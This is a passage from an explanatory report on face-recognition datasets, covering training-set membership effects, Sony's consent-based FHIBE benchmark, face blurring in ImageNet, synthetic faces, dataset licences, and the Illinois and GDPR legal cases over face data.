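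Arguments about release often conflate harm to the people in a dataset with harm to everyone whom a system later searches for. The people pictured lose control of their photographs, which strangers can copy, label and sometimes trace back to a family's Flickr account. The pictures can also resurface, as in experiments described in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), where image generators trained on public web data produced near-copies of their training pictures. Withholding a dataset prevents these harms directly, whatever Hikvision or Google would have done without it, so objections on behalf of the people pictured don't depend on the four premises.

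The people searched are a far larger group, and most of them have never been in a research dataset. By mid-2024 police had made two million searches with Clearview, twice as many as a year before, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a prototype that, after a match, could automatically research the person's online identity, background and associates.

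The harm also falls on people other than those in the dataset. The training pictures in MS-Celeb-1M show people with a public profile, while American mugshot galleries contain disproportionately many African Americans and Hispanics. Better software trained on MS-Celeb-1M makes the people in those galleries easier to find. Deleting an actor's pictures from the dataset doesn't help them, and withholding the whole dataset helps them only if doing so would reduce surveillance.

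### Whether being in the training data makes a person easier to identify

The two harms would overlap if a system were better at recognising the people in its training data. Chris Dulhanty and Alexander Wong, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this in 2020 and believed they were the first to do so.

Dulhanty and Wong used an ArcFace model that others had trained on 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people from MS-Celeb-1M. They took test pictures from VGGFace2, another public dataset of well-known people, and compared its list of names with the training list. Of the people in VGGFace2, 5,902 were on the training list and 3,229 were not. Dulhanty and Wong drew 500 men and 500 women at random from each group, with 50 pictures of each person.

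They then added one picture of a person to about a million MegaFace faces and searched for it with each of that person's other 49 pictures. They repeated this for every picture, for a total of 2.45 million searches per group. The table shows how often the added picture was the top result.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.7% | 75.7% | 4.0 points |
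| Women | 80.9% | 74.2% | 6.8 points |
| Men | 78.5% | 77.3% | 1.2 points |

The gap was similar when the hidden picture only had to rank among the first ten (4.2 points) or the first hundred (3.5 points). The model failed to rank the hidden picture first about a fifth more often for people it hadn't trained on. Dulhanty and Wong call the difference modest but find it troubling, given the lack of consent.

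However, staying out of the dataset offered little protection. When the model searched among a million strangers for someone it had not been trained on, it still ranked the right person first in three searches out of four.

The experiment can't establish that inclusion caused the whole gap. Nobody assigned people to the training data at random, and those on both lists may be more famous or have clearer photographs. Because both datasets came from the web, some test pictures may also have been in the training data, and Dulhanty and Wong report no check for this. Matching by name can put people in the wrong group. The difference between women and men would also be surprising if inclusion were the only cause. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training data contained too few women for the model to perform well on new ones.

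The experiment used only one model and one training set, and its results were reported without a margin of error. The millions of searches make the result look more precise than it is, since they involve only 1,000 people per group. The test was also closed-set, so it doesn't show how inclusion affects false alarms.

Wu and colleagues came closer to a test of cause by changing the training data. They trained six face-recognition methods on a version of MS-Celeb-1M without the people they had found in LFW, and again on a version that kept these people and dropped the same number of others. Averaged over the six methods, including the LFW people made almost no difference on ordinary LFW pictures, where scores are already near 100%. It added about 0.6 percentage points when the faces had artificial masks and 1.0 when the pictures had been altered to fool the software. (The paper gives an overall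 gain of 0.44 points, but its row of averages nearly repeats the results of a single method. The six methods average 0.38.)

Even this small gain appeared only after the researchers cleaned the training labels by merging identities that belonged to the same person.

Dai and colleagues report a much larger gap at the strict thresholds that real systems use. They took a model trained on WebFace42M and tested it on people from MS-Celeb-1M, 89% of whom were also in its training data. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million across the whole group, the model missed 1.4% of true matches overall and 4.7% for the people it hadn't trained on.

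The model also rated those people as more similar to one another. Keeping their own false matches down to one in a million required a threshold so high that the model missed 19% of their true matches. Being in the training data may therefore make a person easier to find but also less likely to be mistaken for someone else.

But the people missing from WebFace42M weren't chosen at random either, and they may be less well known and have worse photographs than those included. Dai and colleagues present the result as a flaw in how researchers report accuracy, not as an effect of inclusion in the dataset.

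Öztürk and Marcel (2026) did use random selection in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*. They trained 180 models on between 1,000 and about 206,000 people from a single dataset, then compared those people's embeddings with the embeddings of people they had left out. The difference shrank steadily as they added people to the training data. It looked larger when the comparison group came from other datasets, with different poses, ages or picture quality, which suggests that part of Dai and colleagues' gap may have a similar cause. If the pattern continues to larger sets, a commercial system trained on millions of people would reveal less about whose pictures it had trained on, and it would find a stranger about as easily as someone in the dataset.

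## Consent, blurring and synthetic faces

Before releasing a dataset, its creators can ask the people in it for consent, hide their faces, or generate faces that belong to nobody. Each method costs money or reduces accuracy, and mainly protects the people in the data. Face recognition also works on strangers, so creators who treat everyone in a dataset well can still help someone build a system that searches for everybody else.

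### Consent and payment in FHIBE

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is probably the most thorough attempt so far to build a public collection of images of people with their consent. Developers use it to check whether a vision system works worse for some groups than for others. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) report in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that it contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 countries and territories. That is fewer photographs than Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contained in 2007.

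Companies that recruit online workers found the participants, who could send in photographs they already had. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what recruiters had to tell people first, including the pay range, that the pictures and personal details would be public, and that strangers might use them for deepfakes or catfishing. Participants then signed a consent form. They also had to pass a short English test because all the documents were in English. Sony excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including Illinois, which has a biometric privacy law.

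Participants received at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment was 12 times that. Sony used an image generator to paint over the whole bodies of people who had not consented, such as passers-by in the background, and staff checked every picture by hand.

Anyone in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to remove the person's pictures within 30 days, publish a new version of the dataset and email all registered users to delete the old one. Unlike Duke, it keeps a record of who has downloaded the data. But participants agreed that withdrawing would not affect software or publications that others had already derived from their pictures.

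In October 2026, Sony asked all users of its FHIBE dataset to delete their copies immediately. It had moved the dataset to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, and Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences. Users who still want the dataset must register again on the new platform. Sony knows who received the dataset, but it has to trust them to delete their copies.

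### What consent costs and where it fails

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs, or $10.75 each, and rejected most of them. It dropped 5,855, a fifth of the total, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It spent another $450,000 on quality checks, legal advice and a data platform, which brings the cost to about $74 per released photograph, not counting the work of 25 Sony staff.

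That is affordable for a benchmark but not for most training sets. At $10.75 each, the 5.8 million pictures in the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M would cost about $62 million. A bigger project could probably negotiate a lower price, and face recognition needs far fewer labels than FHIBE provides. But a university laboratory would still struggle to pay a tenth of that.

FHIBE is also a somewhat easier test than pictures from the web. People in it tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models scored better on it than on scraped datasets. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which roughly estimates how many truly different images a collection contains. FHIBE scored 70. COCO, a popular scraped dataset, scored 86, and two earlier collections made with consent scored 29 and 42.

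The person who signs a consent form may not be the person in the photograph. Some participants apparently sent in other people's photographs to collect the payment, and Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. Its staff then picked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people at random, searched for their pictures online and found matches for 14. At that rate, a search would also find matches for more than 50 of the people they didn't check. A match isn't proof of fraud, since people put their own photographs online, and a stolen picture may not turn up in a search. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay made cheating more attractive, especially because recruiters paid more for hard-to-find participants, such as older people.

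Smaller collections avoid some of these problems because the researchers know everyone in them. CMU Face Images contains 640 black-and-white pictures of 20 people. *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) describes them as members of the research team who consented, but notes that no information is available on the type of consent they gave. Twenty people are too few to train a face-recognition system.

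Recruiting whoever is nearby also skews a dataset. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, including one who had filmed volunteers assembling IKEA furniture. Most of the volunteers were computer-science students in their early twenties, and only a quarter were women. The dataset's team wanted more women but ran out of resources.

For their own dataset, Haffar and colleagues collected 132,816 pictures of 640 celebrities, using a search engine's filter for public-domain and Creative Commons images. They argue that European privacy law allows this because the celebrities had made the pictures public. But a copyright licence normally comes from the photographer, who can't consent on behalf of the person in the picture. Xiang and colleagues call it a common mistake to think that such a licence settles the privacy question.

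### Blurring the faces in ImageNet

Hiding faces takes much less work than asking permission, and it reduces accuracy only slightly for datasets that aren't about people. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* tested this on the best-known part of ImageNet. Amazon's face-detection software first marked the faces, and online workers then corrected the results. In 20 categories chosen because the software was likely to do badly, it missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 images. The workers reduced this to 0.95.

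The researchers made one copy of the dataset with the 562,626 faces blurred and another with a plain grey box over each face. They then trained 15 kinds of neural network on the original and on each copy, and tested each network on images treated the same way as its training data. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Measure | Faces blurred | Faces covered |
|---|---|---|
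| First guess correct | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Correct answer among first five guesses | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Blurring faces reduced average accuracy only slightly, but the drop was larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Top-five accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels.

Networks trained on the altered images were also about as good a starting point for other tasks. The researchers trained them further to recognise scenes, detect objects and identify facial attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. On the face task, blurring helped some kinds of network and hurt others.

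The study didn't test whether anyone could train a face-recognition system on the altered pictures, but covering the faces would prevent this. Such a system learns from close crops of faces, and here every crop would be the same grey rectangle. Blurring is weaker because it leaves some of the information in place. ImageNet's labels wouldn't help much in training such a system either, since a label such as "harmonica" doesn't identify the person playing it.

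Covering faces does much less to prevent person re-identification than to prevent face recognition. A copy of DukeMTMC-ReID with every face covered would still show which pictures belong to the same student, along with the student's coat and backpack. Gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, can work from the moving outline of a body, so it hardly needs the face.

People can also remain recognisable to someone who knows them, or to software that has other pictures of them. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* points to height and clothing as clues, and Xiang and colleagues add tattoos and birthmarks. Painting over the whole body, as Sony did with bystanders, removes these clues, but this wouldn't work for a re-identification dataset, which needs people to match.

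The ImageNet researchers warn against treating blurring as a guarantee of privacy. Automatic face detectors may miss some groups more often than others, which is one reason the researchers had people check the results. They also released the locations of all the faces. Anyone who still has the original images can use these to find the faces, although ordinary detection software would already find most of them.

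### Rendered and generated faces

Synthetic faces could in principle allow training sets of any size that contain no real person's face. Researchers either render the faces with computer graphics or generate them with a neural network.

DigiFace-1M is a dataset of rendered faces. Rendering usually starts with a 3D model of the human head, built from scans of real people. Software varies the shape to create a new person, adds hair, clothes and accessories, and renders the result from different angles and under different lighting. Haffar and colleagues report that DigiFace-1M has 72 pictures each of 10,000 invented people and five each of another 100,000, or 1.22 million in all. The labels are correct because each picture is rendered from a known head.

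In a 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite a cost of $7,200 per 100,000 rendered images, or about seven cents each. At that price, a set as large as DigiFace-1M would cost about $88,000. They consider rendering expensive, and it is the least popular of the methods they reviewed.

Generators trained on photographs produce most newer synthetic face datasets. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs and can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

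Generating one convincing face is no longer difficult, but a training set needs many pictures of the same invented person. If these look too similar, the recognition system doesn't learn to recognize someone with a new haircut or in bad lighting. If they vary too much, they no longer show one person and the labels are wrong. Two invented people can also look alike.

The review found 25 synthetic face datasets, 16 of them available to other researchers. The table compares the accuracy of systems trained on the best ones with that of systems trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace.

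| Training set | Faces | Accuracy on standard tests | Available from its makers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariFace | Generated | 95.67% | No |
| VIGFace | Generated | 94.91% | No |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 94.70% | No longer |
| Vec2Face | Generated | 93.52% | Yes |
| CemiFace | Generated | 93.22% | Yes |

The best public sets therefore come within about 1.5 points of CASIA-WebFace, but that is a modest target. In Deng and colleagues' search test, a network trained on the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M identified three times as many people as one trained on CASIA-WebFace. Nearly matching CASIA-WebFace shows that synthetic faces are good enough for much academic research, but not that they can replace the largest real datasets.

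### Testing without real faces

Researchers who train only on synthetic faces have still tested their systems on real ones, such as LFW. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, asked whether they could drop the real faces there too. They ran 24 recognition models on 12 synthetic sets and seven real benchmarks, and checked whether the synthetic sets put the models in the same order. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

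$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_n^2)}{n^3-n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $d_1$ is the difference between the first model's places in the two rankings, $d_2$ is the same for the second model, and so on. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1.

The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, both averaged 0.87 for agreement with real benchmarks across several measures of error. On accuracy, they agreed with the real benchmarks almost as well as the real benchmarks agreed with one another. Two sets designed specifically for testing did much worse. SynMulti-PIE scored 0.03, about what a random order would give, and ControlFace10k scored −0.52, meaning it tended to rank better models lower.

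Agreement fell even for the good sets when the threshold allowed no false matches, to 0.79 for MorphFace and 0.77 for Vec2Face. The researchers attribute this drop to pairs of invented people in synthetic sets who look unnaturally alike. It matters for surveillance because searching a large gallery requires a very strict threshold. Synthetic tests are therefore good enough for choosing between two designs in a laboratory, but they are weak support for a supplier's claim about rare errors.

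### Where the generators learned what faces look like

A generator of synthetic faces has to learn from real photographs, which have often come from the web. Haffar and colleagues describe FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits downloaded from Flickr to help develop generative adversarial networks. Like the photographs in MegaFace, the portraits had Creative Commons licences. A synthetic dataset made by a generator trained on such pictures derives from a scraped dataset, even though none of its faces belongs to a real person.

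Image generators have produced near-copies of their training pictures, so some synthetic faces may also resemble a real person closely enough to expose that person. The 2025 review therefore proposes comparing synthetic faces with the most similar real ones in the generator's training set and rejecting methods whose results point to a particular individual.

The review also recommends that generators use only photographs of people who consented or, as a future goal, no real photographs at all. Using photographs with consent is more practical, though it involves the kind of costs Sony had. Rendering makes consent easier to get, because people normally have to be present for a head scan and researchers can ask them then.

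### People outside the dataset

FHIBE shows how a dataset can respect its participants and still improve face recognition. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* lists face verification among the tasks it supports. Xiang and colleagues tested three verification models, including ArcFace, and found all three less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". They traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyles in this group and suggested that developers make their models handle changes in hairstyle better.

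Face embeddings that are less affected by hairstyle would help a woman whose phone fails to recognise her after a haircut. But a system that searches a watch list can use the same embeddings, so the improvement would also make her easier to find after a change of hairstyle. Both could happen even if she never took part in FHIBE.

Sony tried to limit this through its terms of use. According to Hutiri and Hoag, users may not train systems on FHIBE, except for tools that detect or reduce bias, and may not try to identify the participants. The terms also forbid using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement or for detecting suspicious behaviour. These terms protect people outside the dataset, which consent alone does not do. However, a company that sells one model to both phone makers and the police could test it on FHIBE for the phone makers and pass the benefit on to the police. Axios' *Mozilla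 establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) makes the general point that such terms are harder to enforce than to write.

Blurring has no comparable effect on downstream use. When the ImageNet researchers trained a detector to find people in photographs, it scored 84.4 after pre-training on the original images and 84.8 after pre-training on the blurred ones, a difference within the margin of error. A company that wants to track people across cameras can therefore start from the blurred version without a measurable loss in detecting them.

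Synthetic faces could even make surveillance systems easier to build. Much of the criticism that preceded the withdrawals concerned the people pictured, such as the Duke students. A supplier that trains on synthetic faces has no pictured subjects who could complain to a newspaper or ask for deletion, and its customers can still search for real people.

Orr and Crawford raise a related concern about datasets meant to make systems fairer. Collecting more pictures of a marginalised group may reduce errors, but it doesn't remove the harm of using the system to watch that group. They call this "predatory inclusion". The argument is strongest where police already watch a community closely, and weaker where the main danger is that an officer stops the wrong person.

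Creators who want to influence how others use their datasets have to consider the labels as well as the faces. QMUL-SurvFace was easy to build because its makers could reuse the person numbers in older datasets. A dataset for counting people, like Brainwash, works without such numbers. Leaving them out makes the next dataset harder to build, though misuse is still possible, since the MegaFace team used software to group unlabelled faces.

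## Licences, access conditions and biometric law

Sony's terms for FHIBE are meant to control what strangers do with photographs after downloading them. Most creators who want this kind of control attach a licence, a written permission that sets out what users may do and on what conditions. Writing a licence takes almost no effort, but its effect depends on who has accepted it, what it forbids and whether anyone enforces it. Laws on biometric data also bind people who never accepted any terms, but these laws have gaps too, usually starting with their limited geographic reach.

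### What a licence can bind

Several people may hold rights in one dataset. Photographers normally own the copyright in their pictures. The dataset's creators may have rights in the labels and the way they arranged the material, and can require downloaders to accept a contract. Anyone who trains a network on the data picks a licence for the weights. The people in the pictures usually hold none of these rights.

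A contract binds only those who accept it. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M, as Peng and colleagues describe it, prohibited users from redistributing the dataset or anything derived from it. A research group that downloaded the pictures from Microsoft and then posted them on a file-sharing site would have breached the licence, but anyone who downloaded them from that site would not have agreed to it. Against those people, Microsoft would have to rely on copyright, which it probably doesn't own because it didn't take the photographs.

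DukeMTMC used a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for sharing creative work. The licence let anyone copy and change the footage, provided that they credited the creators, made no commercial use of it and released derivatives on the same terms. It also barred them from adding restrictions. The group that cropped images of individual students from the video to make DukeMTMC-ReID therefore couldn't have forbidden police use of the result.

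Dataset licences are hardest to apply to trained weights. The licences for DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and ImageNet all left it unclear how their non-commercial terms applied to a network trained on the images. A company that trains a product on ImageNet fairly clearly breaks the terms, but it is uncertain whether a company also breaks them by downloading a network that a university has already trained on ImageNet, which gives it nearly the same benefit.

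Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which developers asked how data licences apply to trained models. According to one reply, more or less everyone assumes that they don't apply, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient". A PyTorch representative, citing the project's lawyers, wrote that weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but that there was no official answer. A Keras representative thought that weights generally have a licence of their own and told users to consult a lawyer. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and a few forum posts can't show how companies in general behave, but they do show that representatives of two of the most popular tools couldn't tell users what the licence meant.

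Dataset creators can state in their terms how those terms apply to models trained on the data. The Montreal Data License, a template from 2019, lets them set conditions for such models.

### Limiting commerce, uses or users

Dataset creators can restrict commercial use, rule out particular applications, or limit who gets a copy. The table gives some examples.

| Condition | Example | What it leaves open |
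|---|---|---|
| No commercial use | DukeMTMC: "You may not use the material for commercial purposes" | Use by police, armies and other public bodies |
| Research only | MS-Celeb-1M: "for the limited purpose of conducting non-commercial research" | Arguably, research that surveillance companies publish |
| Forbidden uses | FHIBE: no testing of tools for law enforcement | Improvements that carry over from permitted tests |
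| Approval of each user | Diversity in Faces: an IBM researcher checked each request | What people do with their copies |

Non-commercial licence terms are poorly suited to preventing surveillance. As Peng and colleagues point out, government use isn't commercial, although it can raise equal or greater ethical concerns. The Chinese army university that published re-identification research on the Duke footage probably complied with the non-commercial term.

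SenseTime and Hikvision are harder to judge. Company researchers may publish a paper to advance the field, to advertise or to improve a product, and often do so for all three reasons. Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use of DukeMTMC, but Dahua's announcements of its records on the Duke data come close to commercial use because they also promoted its products.

A licence can instead list forbidden uses. Responsible AI licences, which are mostly for trained models, permit everything except a list of harmful uses, and require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the same restrictions. A face dataset's licence could similarly forbid tracking people in public places. This ban would apply to police as well as companies, because it wouldn't depend on whether the use is commercial.

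But whoever writes the list has to foresee the uses, and DukeMTMC's creators didn't foresee QMUL-SurvFace. A broad ban can also prohibit uses that its writers would welcome. Sony's terms, read literally, would stop an independent auditor from using FHIBE to show that a police system works worse for some groups. For derivatives, Peng and colleagues suggest that creators avoid having to foresee every type by approving some in advance and requiring permission for all others.

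Approving each user is the most demanding option, and a lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how IBM did this for its Diversity in Faces dataset. The dataset listed measurements of the faces in a million Flickr photographs, such as the distances between features, symmetry and skin colour, to help researchers judge whether their own datasets were varied enough. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), applicants had to complete a questionnaire and accept terms that allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited identifying anyone in the pictures. An IBM researcher then verified that the purpose was legitimate research and emailed a link to a temporary folder.

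Two people working for Microsoft obtained the dataset this way in February 2019. One, a contractor, was working out how to compare face-recognition products, including one that Microsoft was considering buying. That purpose doesn't fit well with "non-commercial research", though the judge's account doesn't include what he wrote on the form. The other, an intern, applied with her university credentials and wanted to study how people judge the similarity of faces. Both soon decided that the photographs didn't suit their projects. Microsoft later couldn't confirm where on its systems the contractor had stored his copy, or whether he had stored it there at all.

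Although a person checked each request, IBM gave the data to someone evaluating a possible purchase, and it had little control over the files after sending the link. A stricter check might have caught that person's request, but it would also take more of the creators' time.

### Terms that derivatives dropped

Peng and colleagues also checked whether derivatives kept the original licence's ban on commercial use. They included models trained on ImageNet for comparison.

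| Derivatives | Kept a non-commercial term |
|---|---|
| Datasets made from DukeMTMC | 4 of 4 |
| Datasets made from MS-Celeb-1M | 4 of 7 |
| Code repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 3 of 21 |
| Code repositories with models trained on ImageNet | 3 of 12 |

The Duke licence explicitly required derivatives to carry the same terms, and all four did. Microsoft's licence didn't allow people to distribute derivatives, so it didn't specify how to license them, but people distributed them anyway. Some of these people may never have read the licence, which was hard to find after Microsoft took down the website in 2019.

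The paper's summary describes the other 18 repositories with MS-Celeb-1M models as "released under commercial licenses", but its detailed list shows that only nine had a standard software licence that permits commercial use (seven MIT, one Apache and one BSD). The other nine had no licence. The difference matters legally because publishing a file without a licence doesn't normally give others permission to use it. It may matter less to a developer looking for a working model, since nothing on the page mentions a restriction. Terms could vary even within one project, as with InsightFace, which distributes ArcFace. It stated the non-commercial term in one place where it offered models and no licence in another.

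The researchers located the repositories through links in papers and the first ten results of a GitHub search for each type of model. The count therefore covers the copies that are easiest to find, which are probably also the ones developers use most.

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was released without a licence, so its derivatives had no terms to follow. The warning its creators added in 2019 has no legal force. Peng and colleagues found four companies that advertised their scores on LFW. One of them, Innovative Technology, promoted an "affordable facial recognition system" as 99.88% accurate, citing LFW.

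### The licences on the photographs

Photographs that a dataset's creators collect from the web may already have licences. For *MegaFace Dataset*, Harvey looked up the terms of all 3,311,471 photographs in the training collection, which came from 48,383 Flickr accounts. The photographers had barred commercial use of 2,284,369 photographs, or 69%. All of the licences required users to credit the photographer, but MegaFace did not credit any of the photographers.

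Harvey concludes that each commercial use of the dataset would amount to 3,311,471 violations "if it were to be enforced". That number is right only if the user needs permission, since a copyright licence doesn't matter otherwise. Whether training or testing a network on a photograph requires permission varies between countries and remains disputed. The missing credits are a simpler matter, because the University of Washington copied the photographs and distributed them to thousands of people.

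Later datasets reused MegaFace's photographs. SenseTime funded MegaAge, a 2017 dataset for studying how faces age. Another group made TinyFace in 2018 for recognising people in low-resolution images such as security footage, and a third made DiveFace in 2019 to reduce bias. A 2018 Chinese patent reports tests on MegaFace and reproduces some of its photographs in the figures. A patent on a face-recognition method is hard to reconcile with the university's non-commercial terms.

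Confusion about licences predates MegaFace. Open Future's *Adam Harvey on CC licensing of AI training datasets* (2022) summarises Harvey's study of 13 large datasets. The creators of Yahoo's Flickr collection, from which MegaFace took its pictures, had presented the material as "free and legal to use". Harvey argues that Yahoo's reputation provided a "legal smokescreen" for later dataset makers. Several dataset makers said they were committed to openly licensed pictures but ignored the licence conditions, apparently because nobody with legal training was involved.

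Better compliance with the licences would have protected the photographers more than the people they photographed. Someone who uploaded family pictures to Flickr in 2005 could choose whether strangers might reprint or sell them, but the licence offered no choice about face recognition. If the MegaFace team had listed 48,383 names in a credits file and left out the pictures licensed only for non-commercial use, about a million photographs would have remained, equally useful for surveillance.

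### How dataset papers state their terms

Machine-learning conferences have asked for more documentation since MegaFace was released. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers from the dataset track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The sample includes all 158 dataset papers from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. Two of the researchers labelled the first 30 together to agree on categories, then divided up the rest and checked each other's work. The datasets cover subjects from banking to biology, so the results aren't specific to images of people.

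For 136 of the papers (57%), the data came from an existing source, such as a website or an earlier dataset. Many described this step with words like "collecting" or "exporting", which don't show whether the researchers downloaded a file or scraped a site. The papers often left out details of what was filtered out, too. These gaps make it difficult to trace whose pictures or texts are in a dataset, let alone what terms came with them. The 72 papers whose researchers gathered data directly from people or places were much clearer.

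Creators mostly distributed the data through personal or laboratory websites (44 papers), the archive Zenodo (34), GitHub (33) and Google Drive (32). Zenodo keeps versions and gives each dataset a permanent identifier, but a shared Google Drive folder does neither, and the terms may be lost if the folder disappears. Most datasets were available to anyone with the link. A person reviewed access requests for only 20 papers (8%), usually because the data were sensitive, such as health records, or open to misuse, such as deepfakes and satellite images.

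Creative Commons licences were the most common, and 72 papers used one that prohibits commercial use. Another 24 used the MIT licence, a software licence poorly suited to a collection of other people's photographs. The researchers found no licence for 36 papers, although their table lists 30. The licence was in the appendix for 160 papers, in the main text for 54 and on the download page for 16, with some overlap.

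Some creators had considered carefully what they were entitled to license, so a missing licence can be a sign of care as well as neglect. One group had gathered images from Flickr and elsewhere, could not work out who owned them all, and therefore issued no licence. Others released only links to the original images, as Yahoo had done with its Flickr collection.

Only 96 of the 238 papers (40%) discussed ethics, harms or broader impact. Those that discussed privacy mostly wrote about removing names, faces and number plates. Wu and colleagues found little discussion of what dataset creators owe the people whose data they use. A few papers warned against misuse outside the original setting, but most had no reason to consider surveillance because their datasets, such as those of proteins, were unrelated to it.

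### Who could enforce a licence

To enforce a licence, somebody with rights in the data has to discover a breach, prove it and want to act. Breaches are hard to discover because companies rarely disclose what they trained on, and they are even harder to prove. In the discussions that Peng and colleagues collected, one developer remarked that it is "not that easy" to show that a finished product started from ImageNet.

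Those who could sue may also be unwilling to. A university that gave its data away would struggle to show a financial loss, and suing a technology company could mean suing a funder, such as Google in the case of MegaFace. The 48,383 Flickr users whose photos are in MegaFace would each have a claim that costs more to pursue than it is worth. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Harvey describes a case in which a dataset's creators sued a surveillance company over its terms. The people who did sue over a face dataset were Flickr users, who relied on a privacy law rather than a licence.

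### The Illinois suits over Diversity in Faces

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives people rights over scans of their faces. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Vance et al v. Google LLC* (2024) sets out, a private entity must give written notice and get a written release before it obtains a scan of someone's face geometry, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the scan. Anyone affected can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual loss if that is higher. Total damages could be very large for a dataset with a million faces. The act doesn't stop police forces from scanning faces, because they aren't private entities.

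Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, both from Illinois, had posted pictures on Flickr for years. Diversity in Faces contained at least 61 of Vance's photographs and 24 of Janecyk's. Each man appeared in some of his own photographs. Janecyk also photographed people on the streets of Chicago and didn't know most of their names. Those people may also have had a claim, if they learned of the dataset.

In 2020, Vance and Janecyk filed proposed class actions against IBM, which had scanned faces, and against four other companies that they said had obtained the resulting data.

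| Defendant | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| IBM | The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims in May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft | Judgment for Microsoft in October 2022 |
| Amazon | Judgment for Amazon in October 2022 |
| Google | Settlement in October 2025, on undisclosed terms |

IBM argued that the act excludes photographs and that its measurements came from photographs. The judge found this unpersuasive and let most of the claims go ahead, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. This matters for computer vision because nearly every face embedding comes from a photograph. But the court made no final ruling. MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* (2023) reports that the case ended but doesn't give a reason.

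Microsoft won because the Illinois act doesn't apply outside the state, and the court found that the events had not happened "primarily and substantially in Illinois". The contractor had downloaded the dataset in Washington State and the intern in New York. Encrypted pieces of a copy might have been stored in a Chicago data centre, but the court considered that connection too slight. It also rejected the claim that Microsoft had unfairly enriched itself, because there was no evidence that anyone at Microsoft had used the face measurements.

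Google's case lasted longer. The judge dismissed it in March 2024 on similar grounds but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint. At a later hearing, reported by Courthouse News, she said the case would be over if "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois". Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024) reports that in December 2024 she nevertheless let the plaintiffs proceed with claims that Google had collected biometric data without consent and had unjustly enriched itself. She rejected the claim that Google had illegally profited. The two sides then settled, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

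None of the five cases produced a finding that a company broke the law by using a released face dataset. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*, an article by lawyers, notes that the suits were unusual because the plaintiffs had never used the defendants' products or given them any data. In the Microsoft ruling, the judge contrasted this with a case against Facebook, which had itself scanned pictures that Illinois residents uploaded to its service.

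A company that scans its own customers' faces deals directly with people in Illinois and is easier to sue. One that downloads a ready-made dataset in another state gets the photos indirectly, through Flickr, Yahoo and IBM. That distance from the people pictured helped the defence in at least the Microsoft and Amazon cases. Releasing a dataset can therefore give downstream users some legal protection as well as free data.

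Clearview AI scraped and scanned the photographs itself. Illinois residents also sued Clearview, alleging among other things that it had contracts with hundreds of public and private bodies in the state. Clearview agreed to settle in 2023 after mediation, according to Biometric Update's *BIPA defendants take their fates out of courts; Samsung can’t avoid arbitration*.

### European data-protection law and Clearview AI

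The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both police suppliers and universities, whether or not they have accepted a licence. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so anyone who collects or copies it needs a legal basis, such as consent. If they process the photograph to identify the person uniquely, it becomes biometric data, which is subject to stricter rules. People can ask to see their data and to have it deleted.

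The GDPR lets researchers reuse personal data that others collected for a different purpose, provided they take safeguards such as limiting the data to what they need and replacing names with codes. They needn't inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort, and they can refuse a deletion request that would seriously impair the research. Researchers who use biometric data without explicit consent generally also need a national or EU law that permits the work.

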